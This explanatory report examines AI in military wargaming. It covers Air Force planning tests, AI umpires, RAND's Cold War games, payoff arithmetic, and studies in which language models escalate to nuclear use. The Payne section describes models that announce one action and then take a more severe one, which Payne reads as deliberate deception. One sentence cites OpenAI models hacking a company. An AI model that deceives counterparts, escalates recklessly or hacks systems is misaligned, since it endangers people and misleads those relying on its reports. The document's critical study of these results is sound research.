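Major General Robert Claude, who worked on DASH-2, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, he described the mistakes as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He expected later tools to make fewer of them, but thought that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The developers had only two weeks to build their software, which Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) was not enough time for all the necessary checks.

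Checking the AI's solutions could use up much of the time it saves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as in the weaker case, about 90 of every 300 would be faulty. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check 6,000, and checking faster would risk missing subtle errors. A commander would want only a few good options, so a tool that ranked its plans reliably would be much more useful than one that wrote thousands.

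The DASH-3 results look better for AI. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that his team had not observed any hallucinations (false output presented as fact), which Breaking Defense (2026) called a stark contrast with earlier Air Force tests. But the 97% figure is for the best AI tool, while the 48% figure is for typical human performance. The published speeds are also slightly inconsistent. The Air Force says that the AI was "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to less than one would save about 95% of the time.

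These figures also come from the service that is developing the tools, which has described its work more enthusiastically in press releases than its general has. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts General Claude's measured account of DASH-2 with an official statement that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

If the DASH-3 figures hold up, the best tool outperformed the staff in the experiment at writing workable plans quickly. That falls short of superhuman play, which would require beating the best planners. A wargame also demands more than a workable plan, because an opponent will respond to it.

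### Running the game and judging the moves

On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tried out language models as players, umpires and assistants in a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases:

1. The AI played a complete game without people. Its story of events was coherent, but it made critical mistakes in procedure.
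2. People played with the AI's help. It explained the rules well and was less accurate at carrying them out.
3. The staff repeated the cooperative game after putting the rules into a structured format. The AI then followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

The first result is worrying because good storytelling can hide bad umpiring. A language model could vividly describe troops crossing a bridge that was destroyed two turns earlier, and players who read only the story might not notice. The Centre does not give error counts, so it is hard to say how common such mistakes were or how many remained in the third phase. The remedy also has a drawback, because the more of a game its designers write down as structured rules, the closer they come to a rigid game, which an ordinary computer program could judge without a language model.

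The US Army Command and General Staff College ran a larger test two weeks earlier, on 12 November. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes two groups of 16 officers planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. They entered their orders in a spreadsheet, and a language model with access to the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness returned a report on losses, positions and supplies. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each report before continuing.

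The two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, or four to five each on average, while teams working by hand managed one or two each. The groups using AI were therefore roughly two to five times as fast. On the sixth turn, the AI detected a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed.

The officers had to intervene repeatedly. They made the enemy's fire more lethal because the model had underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, stopped supply units from moving without orders, and restated the situation when the exchange became too long for the model's memory. Earlier versions had lost track of events or favoured the American side. These corrections took little time, but the officers had to know enough to spot the mistakes.

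The article also counts hundreds of random repetitions within each turn and concludes that nine turns with AI were worth 900 by hand. That figure is far too high, because a model that underestimates enemy missiles will repeat the same error in every run. Instructors and students at the college wrote the article, and several of them were in the groups tested, so an independent trial would be valuable.

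Neither organisation reports comparing the AI's rulings with those of expert umpires on the same moves, and without such a comparison nobody can call an AI umpire superhuman. Superhuman skill is also hard to establish in scenario writing, because scenarios can be judged on realism or usefulness but not on wins and losses. Language models already write scenarios for a teaching game at the US Army War College, according to War Room (2026).

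### Faster games and quicker analysis

The US Air Force has also built WarMatrix, a system that connects existing combat models and data with AI. It first used the system operationally in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the US Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part and completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the imagined war. Physics-based models informed the rulings, and people remained central to planning and judging.

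The Air Force credits WarMatrix with faster scenario development, repeatable rulings and a clearer record of how players reached their decisions. These benefits are plausible, but the Air Force's announcement includes no comparison with an earlier game. Its only figure for pace, a little over six moves in two weeks, is not obviously fast. The Air Force is nevertheless investing in the system, and Wargaming Weekly lists an $80 million agreement for WarMatrix with a company called CodeMetal.

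The US Naval War College had a more mixed experience with similar technology in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. More than 700 people played for nine days of 20 hours each. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that advanced simulations made combat results more accurate but needed more staff, computing power and space. Players also had to wait between moves while the models ran and people checked the results. The simulations required exact courses, speeds and numbers of missiles, even though the game was about senior commanders' larger decisions. Compton and his colleagues warn that designers may build games around what their models can process.

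The college also gave game records to an AI system called MAGE and compared its findings with those of human analysts. Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools had trouble identifying which of the players' many decisions had mattered. This is far from superhuman analysis, even at a stage where AI might have seemed most likely to help, since language models are good at sorting through large amounts of text.

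### Why a carrier battle suits AI better than a political crisis

Self-play needs instant scores and quick replays, which a computer can provide for a carrier battle because it can track which ships have sunk. In a political game, an umpire may have to decide whether a blockade frightened the other government or made it angrier, and the players may change their minds about what they want. Repeating such games is also slow (Global 21 took nine days to play once), which makes it hard to test the AI properly. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* notes that most wargames run only a few times and leave important variables uncontrolled.

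Quick, frequent decisions also favour a machine. An article in War on the Rocks on computer strategy games points out that AI players have the same units and information as people, so their advantage comes from processing information, deciding and acting. A game of Dota 2, a team battle game, gives a player about 20,000 chances to act, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. Small improvements in each one can add up to a large lead. In a wargame, a team representing a government may make one important decision per turn after hours of discussion, so reacting faster would gain it little.

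### The case for slow progress

Some sceptics doubt that better AI would improve these political games much, even if it arrived soon. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that wargamers usually do not need more precise results. In a game about how leaders react to losing a carrier, for instance, it matters more that the players believe the loss than that the odds of the missile strike are exact.

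Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and doubts that language models will ever play matrix games as experts do. In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions would achieve, and the group or an umpire judges the arguments. Cohen mainly argues that such games exist to study human decisions. People have grudges, loyalties and poor memories, and they care more about survival than a neat solution, so a model that knows more and forgets less than any official would be a worse stand-in for one. Cohen also doubts that designers could rely on a model to keep secrets or follow the rules, citing the OpenAI models that hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

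Cohen's argument is strongest where designers want the AI to represent a human leader. It is weaker against other uses, so "ever" is a strong word. A practice opponent in Command does not have to behave like a person, and an adviser with a good memory would be welcome.

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) raises a problem that also affects advisers. When language models run an open-ended wargame, their text determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. A model that wrongly predicts that a threat will work can make the threat and then rule that it succeeded. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can audit. Until one exists, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to look for faults in the AI.

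## What does winning a game prove about a nuclear crisis?

Winning a game proves that a program can find moves that score well under that game's rules. This is weak evidence that it would give good advice in a nuclear crisis. Before the program can play, a designer has to decide how bad each outcome is and which moves are possible, and the program cannot learn from the game whether those decisions were right. Both sides can also lose in a crisis, so equilibrium play no longer carries the guarantee against losing on average that it has in two-player poker. RAND ran into these problems in the 1950s, when its mathematicians and social scientists built rival games about the Cold War, and again in the 1980s, when it replaced human players with computer programs.

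### The designer chooses the payoffs

A payoff is the number that a designer assigns to an outcome. In Stratego this is easy, because a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, regardless of what it took to capture the flag. In a crisis, the designer has to judge how bad a war would be and express that judgement as a number.

Suppose a government has to choose between conceding and standing firm. Conceding costs it 1. Standing firm gains it 1 if the opponent backs down, which happens with probability p. If the opponent does not back down, war follows and costs W. On average, standing firm is then worth p − (1 − p)W. This is better than −1, the result of conceding, only if

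p > (W − 1)/(W + 1).

| Chance that the opponent backs down (p) | Cost of war (W) | Average result of standing firm | Result of conceding | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | −0.55 | −1 | Stand firm |
| 0.95 | 100 | −4.05 | −1 | Concede |
| 0.90 | 30 | −2.10 | −1 | Concede |

When p is 0.95, the advice changes at W = 39. Two designers could agree about every fact of the crisis and still build programs that gave opposite advice, because one thought war 30 times as bad as conceding and the other 100 times. Each program would be playing perfectly for the value of W its designer chose. Many people would call both values far too low for a nuclear war. But if W is 10,000, standing firm makes sense only when p is above 0.9998, and nobody can estimate an opponent's resolve that precisely.

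The designer chooses W, the number of points the simulator subtracts after each simulated war. If W is 30, millions of games will make the program very good at avoiding a 30-point loss, but they will provide no evidence that 30 was the right number.

Self-play estimates p only from how often a copy of the program backs down. That frequency depends on W, the penalty for war that the designer set, so a bad guess about W can distort the estimate of p as well.

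RAND's mathematicians had to make such guesses in the mid-1950s, when they built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reproduces their table of losses from a hydrogen bomb attack. In one row, the target lost 50% of its capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its military strength. This row applied if nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. Otherwise the losses were 30%, 15% and 15%. A third level of attack always took 60%, 40% and 30%.

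The first two rows reward striking first, because a country that has already been hit does only about half as much damage when it hits back. The table also counts only the worst attack a country suffers in a year, so a second attack of the same severity would do no further harm. A program trained on this table might well learn to strike early because of the table's arithmetic, which may have little to do with real arsenals.

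### The designer also lists the moves

A Stratego program can choose from every legal move because the rules define them all, but leaders in a crisis can invent new options. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and privately assured Moscow that American missiles would leave Turkey. A program limited to an air strike, an invasion and a protest might have compared those three perfectly, but it could not have proposed the blockade or the deal over Turkey.

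Fixed rules can also allow things that could not happen. In one run of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs among their first moves. A third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. That player did very well under the rules, but the result is not useful advice for governments in the Middle East. The game's designers also left out accidental and unauthorised launches, so a player could not lose through either.

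Adding more moves to the game helps only if the designer also specifies their effects. A designer who adds "offer a secret deal" has to decide how often the other side accepts it, how often it leaks and what happens at home if it does. Each of these decisions adds another guess to the rules, and the program will select moves as if that guess were correct.

RAND's social scientists let players in their own Cold War game write down any move they liked. Referees rejected a move only if the government in question could not really have made it. Another team played "Nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. Moves were secret, but referees could leak part of one, or a false version of it, to the other side.

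This is much more like a crisis, but a program could not have practised on it millions of times. Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, saw the difficulty while the mathematicians were still designing their game. A realistic game would soon overwhelm the players with its complexity and nobody could repeat it exactly, but they would have to oversimplify the game to make it easy to repeat.

A crisis game may have no winning move. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a game about a crisis between the United States and China. Its designers built it to have no best action, so no program could be superhuman at it.

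### Both sides can lose

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that strategists had paid too much attention to zero-sum games. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he used the term "mixed-motive games" for contests like a nuclear crisis, in which the players are partly opponents and partly partners. Each wants the other to back down, but both want to avoid a war.

The stand-firm example becomes a game of this kind if the opponent faces the same choice with the same payoffs. In the table below, W is 30, and each cell lists the government's payoff first.

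| | Opponent concedes | Opponent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Government concedes | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Government stands firm | 1, −1 | −30, −30 |

This game has three equilibria. In the first, the government stands firm and the opponent concedes. Neither can gain by changing its choice alone, since the government would give up its gain of 1 and the opponent would lose 30 instead of 1. The second is the same with the roles reversed. In the third, each side chooses at random, conceding with probability 29/31, the threshold (W − 1)/(W + 1) from the earlier formula. In this equilibrium, both stand firm and go to war in about one crisis in 240.

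In a two-player zero-sum game with several equilibria, a strategy from one is still safe against a strategy from another. That isn't true here, so it matters a great deal which equilibrium each side plays. Suppose each government trains its own program, and each program settles on the equilibrium in which its own side stands firm. Both programs are playing equilibrium strategies, but if the governments follow them, they will fight a war in which each loses 30.

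The random strategy isn't safe either. It averages −1 against an opponent who plays the same way, but about −2.9 against one who always stands firm. Only conceding limits the loss to 1 whatever the opponent does. A program designed to make its worst possible result as good as it can be, as an equilibrium strategy does in poker, would therefore concede every time. An opponent who noticed this could make one demand after another.

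Schelling's explanation of how people choose between equilibria makes the problem harder for a program. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station had no higher payoff than any other landmark, so people succeeded by guessing what others would find obvious. Schelling thought that limits in war often work the same way. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons, for example, is simple enough for both sides to recognise without discussing it.

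A program trained against copies of itself will learn the conventions those copies follow, which may be quite different from what a foreign leader finds obvious. Schelling argued that nobody could work out by logic alone what other people will find obvious, any more than they could prove by logic that a joke is funny. They would have to see how people react. This is a serious objection to treating self-play as practice for a crisis, because a program can become superhuman at a game through self-play without observing a single human reaction.

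Commitments also work differently in a mixed-motive game. A poker player never gains by announcing a move in advance or by giving up options. In the crisis game, a government can gain by making it impossible for itself to concede, because an opponent that sees this does best to back down. If both governments do it at the same moment, they go to war. The tactic depends on the other side noticing and believing the commitment, and the designer of a simulator must also make assumptions about that.

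### Bargaining with shared risk

Schelling also asked how anyone could believe a threat of nuclear war when carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. He answered that a government can threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side has chosen. It might send ships so close to the opponent's that a collision or a frightened captain could start the fighting. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where anyone might slip. Two governments in a crisis can each step a little further down until one finds the risk intolerable.

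Under the stand-firm formula, a government that expects its opponent to give way unless war breaks out first should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 2/(W + 1), where W is the loss it expects from war. A government that sets W at 30 should accept a risk of up to about 6.5%, while one that sets it at 100 should stop at about 2%. A naval manoeuvre that created a 4% risk would therefore make the second government back down but not the first.

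To give good advice about the manoeuvre, a program would need to know the opponent's W as well as its own side's. The opponent has a reason to hide it, since a government that seems less afraid of war can win more concessions. The program would also need to know how much risk the manoeuvre creates. That risk depends on accidents, misunderstandings and the behaviour of junior officers, which are hard to model and which RAND's mathematicians had left out.

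### RAND's two Cold War games

The mathematicians had hoped their game could eventually test real Cold War strategies. Each player represented a centre of power, and together they managed nineteen countries with simple economies based on five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organise strikes and sabotage, and go to war. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought political experts should help set up the model and supply its data, but not use their intuition during play.

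The players used nuclear weapons in several of these games. The last game covered about two imagined years and ended when atomic war broke out. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer replied that it was full of threats, bribes and intrigues.

RAND's social scientists rejected the whole design. They thought the mathematicians had only hidden human judgement in the choice of variables, rather than removing it from the game. They played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior American diplomats joined the fourth game, and the teams worked on it almost full-time for a month. Joseph Goldsen, who played on the American team, observed that governments differ in how many casualties they will accept and how long they will wait for a gain. A single table of payoffs for every country would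 miss these differences.

The social scientists' game never reached nuclear war. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in their publications became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Emery concludes that the game's realism engaged the players' emotions and moral intuitions, while the mathematicians' abstractions made it easy to launch nuclear weapons.

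That is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two games also had different players, rules and lengths. The mathematicians' players could see one another's boards, while the social scientists' players moved in secret. The loss table rewarded striking first, which could explain some of the difference even if emotion played no part. Emery acknowledges that it is uncertain why the mathematicians' players were so willing to use nuclear weapons.

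There is better evidence that open games with experienced players usually end without players using nuclear weapons. Emery cites a study by the political scientist Reid Pauly of 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, many descended from the social scientists' design. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. But this is still evidence about how people behave in games. A research group that relied on only one of RAND's two designs could have concluded that a superpower crisis tends to go nuclear or that it does not, depending on which design it used.

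Lamparth and colleagues, citing Emery, write that when the US military replaced human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also more likely to go nuclear. Emery's article does not show this, because people played both of the games it compares. It supports a narrower claim, that people used nuclear weapons more readily in a rigid, abstract game than in an open, realistic one. The confusion may have come from Helmer's description of the human player as "something like an analogue computer". Emery mentions that RAND later moved towards computer-based games, but does not report how often those went nuclear.

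### Ivan and Sam

RAND later replaced the players with machines. In 1979 the US Department of Defense asked for better ways to study nuclear strategy, and the work that became the Rand Strategy Assessment Center began in April 1980. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) explain that games played by human teams were slow, covered only one scenario each and could not be repeated exactly. Players also lost interest after a few repetitions, and keeping enough experts available was expensive.

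The system had a Red Agent that made decisions for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent that made them for the United States. A third program represented other countries, and a fourth worked out the results of combat. In its early experiments, the simulated war began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended with nuclear attacks between the superpowers. Analysts could change an assumption and run the simulation again. RAND later called the system the RAND Strategy Assessment System, the name used in its *Sam and Ivan*.

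These agents did not learn by self-play. Analysts wrote several versions of each, called Ivans for the Soviet leadership and Sams for the American. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, describe how an analyst would create one:

1. Write a short essay on the leadership's view of the world, its strategy, its values and its temperament.
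2. Fill in a checklist that covers, among other things, its willingness to use nuclear weapons.
3. Rank the ways in which it might escalate or de-escalate a conflict.
4. Sketch the choices it would consider in a few important situations, and draw some guiding principles from them.
5. Turn all this into a large number of if-then rules. One rule might be that if NATO mobilises, this Ivan takes it as a warning of conventional war in Europe.

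If an Ivan then launched a nuclear attack, the result would partly reflect what its author had written in the second step. The agents' moves also came from people, because the agents chose among branching war plans that experts had prepared. Each side knew the other's possible plans but not its decisions, so they could, in Davis and Winnefeld's words, "play chess".

The system handled mixed motives better than the mathematicians' game had. Davis and Winnefeld stressed that one side's objectives are seldom simply the opposite of the other's. They also let agents make mistakes. For example, Red could plan with a false picture of Blue or receive its intelligence late. This matters because they thought a general nuclear war was more likely to come from misunderstandings in a smaller conflict than from either side's confidence that it could win.

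RAND's researchers were fairly modest about what the agents could prove. Davis and Winnefeld wrote that the results could be no better than the programmed rules. Davis and colleagues said that nobody could validate such a model the way one tests a program that solves equations, since there had been few superpower crises and no superpower wars. They expected analysts to overrule some of its decisions, and even to find them funny. Their standards for success, none of which required an agent to win, were whether the models usually did as well as human control teams, whether they accounted for the factors that experienced people thought important, and whether they helped analysts think more clearly.

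### Human advisers also make assumptions

Supporters of a machine adviser can reply that human advisers have the same faults. An official who tells a president to stand firm must also have some idea of how bad a war would be and how likely the opponent is to back down. The official may also consider only a few options, and has probably never stated a value for W or p. Davis and colleagues point out that a leader who refuses to model an opponent still relies on an implicit model, which may be wrong.

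People who write a program at least have to state some of their assumptions. Levin and Builder (1982) say in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* that RAND designed its machine players to make the reasons for their actions explicit and reproducible, so that people could debate them. A specialist who disagreed with an Ivan could point to the rule that was wrong. Davis and colleagues found that writing the rules often clarified disagreements between people. Two analysts who seemed to disagree about whether Moscow would use nuclear weapons might find that they actually disagreed about how likely a certain situation was. RAND's researchers called the system an "assumptions trap", because anyone who wanted it to produce a particular war had to state what would have to be true for that war to happen.

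This is a good argument for using programs to analyse a crisis, but not for trusting a program's advice because it wins games. In the stand-firm example, a program would be most useful if it showed the president that, with a 95% chance of the opponent backing down, standing firm makes sense only if war would be less than 39 times as bad as conceding. The president would then have to decide whether it is. If a program that had beaten every general who played it told the president only to stand firm, the president would not get to make that judgement.

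The reply also fits RAND's agents better than newer ones. Analysts could write the RAND agents' rules in a programming language close to English, so a reader who knew little about programming could find the rule behind a decision. In a program trained by self-play, only the payoffs and the rules of the game are easy to read, because the strategy is spread across the settings of a neural network. A large language model may have no stated value for war, although its users can give it objectives.

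Human advisers also have the advantage of disagreeing with each other. If ten officials have different views of how bad a war would be, their argument may alert the president that the decision depends on that judgement. Ten copies of one program all use the same number for how bad the war would be. RAND dealt with this by writing several versions of Ivan and Sam with different values. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, still recommend that AI for wargames allow both for catastrophes that nobody wins and for conflicts with meaningful winners and losers.

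The equivalent for a self-play adviser would be to retrain it for each plausible value of W and show leaders where the advice changes. If each run cost about as much as training Ataraxos, a government could easily afford hundreds. Officials would still have to decide which values were plausible.

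## Do AI models escalate in simulated nuclear crises, and why?

Large language models often escalate when they play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. In the best-known experiment, they reached the level its designer calls tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. Yet models almost never recommend using nuclear weapons when researchers ask them about a single decision, and some games between AI players end peacefully. The models contribute to the escalation, since different models behave differently under the same rules. The goals, scoring and wording that researchers choose seem to matter too, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

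### The 2024 study

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) drew attention to escalation by language models. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day the countries chose from 27 preset actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and Rivera's team ran each one ten times, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design.

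All five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2) escalated to some degree, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback, escalated most. In such training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. The result suggests that human feedback may restrain escalation, but a single model is weak evidence. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

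### How Payne's tournament worked

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more detailed experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries in the game loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, while State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each turn had four steps:

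1. **Reflect.** Each model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own ability to predict what the rival would do.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. **Decide.** It announced a signal, meaning a public statement of what it intended to do, and separately chose an action. The two could differ. It also had to explain how its action fitted its forecast.
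4. **Resolve.** The simulator revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had taken the more severe one.

A side won outright if it got five points ahead in territory. Otherwise, the game ended at a time limit.

The models chose actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres), but showed the models only the descriptions. All-out conventional war is 100, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, firing a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target is 450, and threatening major cities while demanding surrender is 850.

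Any action at 125 or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, depending on how risky the model itself had judged the situation. An accident moved the action one to three rungs higher. The model whose action had changed learned that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the more severe action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

### How often did the models go nuclear?

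Payne reports some rates per game and others per model. The per-game rates count a game if either player reached the given escalation level. The per-model rates cover 14 appearances for each model, 12 against other models and two from the game in which it played both sides.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games with at least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
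| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear attack (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three attacks in the tournament |

Press accounts disagree about these figures. Tom's Hardware and a statement from King's College London repeated the 95% rate for tactical use. But Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75% of games and strategic threats at about half. The three models' individual rates average 76% for tactical use and 43% for strategic threats, so Live Science may have mistaken rates per model for rates per game.

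The label "tactical use" is also slightly misleading, because Payne's band starts at 450 but includes the threats at 850 and 950, which do not involve firing anything. On three occasions, a model made one of these threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so actual nuclear use occurred in between 17 and 20 of the 21 games. That is still a very high rate, but accidents could have caused some of it, since an accident can turn a nuclear threat at 350 into a strike at 450.

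The share of games that include nuclear use also depends on how long the games last. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). Payne counts 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%. The models reached this level in almost every game but did something less severe on most turns.

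Nuclear escalation rarely made a rival back down. In Payne's paper, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after actions at 125 or above on the escalation scale, which include signals as well as nuclear use. After actions at 450 or above, they de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's own blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), both apply the 25% figure to nuclear use alone.

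### Why did no model concede?

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices. When models de-escalated, they used less violence but conceded nothing. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for the models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

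The rules and instructions offer a simpler explanation for at least part of this, because they gave the models little reason to concede. Territory moved towards whichever side took the more severe action, so a model that conceded while its rival did anything else would lose ground. Payne had also told the models that backing down would be disastrous. In one scenario, three allies would reconsider their security commitments if they saw weakness.

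The scoring was also lenient on players who started nuclear wars. The game counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a player who attacked alone could win. Every game between different models ended with a winner. This is another form of the payoff problem, because the score left out the damage a nuclear war would do to the winning country.

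Even so, the rules don't fully explain the escalation, because the models responded to them very differently. In the scenario about watchful allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a homeland military base, and their game ended after 19. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for the full 40 turns. It was the only game in the tournament without "tactical use".

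### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had an explicit deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The results against other models differed greatly between the two formats.

| | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
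| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, reaching 450 in only one of its six appearances, and its rivals learned that they could escalate without much risk. In the deadline games, it reached 450 every time. In one over mineral rights, for example, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

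GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, all of them among the eight games with deadlines. The sample is small, but this pattern is unlikely to be luck. If the six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the deadline itself caused the change, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. In one deadline scenario, he told the players that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required decisive nuclear action first. In another, he told them that defeat would destroy their political system and that they had to consider all options. None of the open-ended scenarios pushed the players towards nuclear weapons so directly. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario. The contest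 over mineral rights is better evidence that the deadline mattered, because it did not threaten either country's survival and GPT-5.2 still reached at least 450 in both its games there.

Fixed deadlines also reward a nuclear strike on the last turn, because it wins territory and the opponent has no turn left in which to retaliate. GPT-5.2's late attacks may therefore have been a sensible way to win the game, even though the same decision would be catastrophic for a real government, whose opponent could still retaliate.

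Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks resulted from the accident rule. In one game it chose 950, a final warning before a strategic strike, and an accident raised this by one rung to 1000. In the other it chose 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, and an accident raised this by three rungs, the largest possible jump. Payne explains in the main text that GPT-5.2 chose neither attack, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices. Both attacks ended their games by destroying Gemini's side, so two of GPT-5.2's six deadline wins came from attacks more severe than the actions it had chosen. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy attack.

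Payne sees GPT-5.2's habit of stopping short of 1000 as a sign that its training still restrained it under pressure. That is a reasonable reading, but it should do little to reassure a government using the model as an adviser. Several nuclear strikes on an enemy army would be a terrible recommendation even if everything went to plan. An adviser should also allow for accidents, and GPT-5.2 chose actions from which a single accident could lead to all-out war.

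### Signals and deception

Payne also studied how often the models did what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 on the ladder were more severe than it had announced. Payne considers this pattern cunning, since rivals that had come to rely on Claude's signals were often unprepared.

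Payne interprets this as deliberate deception, and some of the models' written reasoning supports him. In one game, Claude described a sudden escalation as exploiting its rival's expectation of restraint. But Payne gives incompatible accounts of when players saw their rivals' signals. In one appendix he writes that players had to decide whether to trust a signal before seeing the rival's action, and in another that the signal became visible only on the following turn. If the second account is right, a false signal could not mislead a rival on the turn it was sent, though it could still affect the model's reputation.

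### What models recommend when asked a single question

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models on 151 scenarios rather than in a game. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. The rest dealt with arms control, whether to seek nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another state's nuclear programme.

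In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or use of nuclear force. The researchers created versions of each scenario for different countries, including the United States, North Korea and India. They added sentences that raised the stakes in some versions. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

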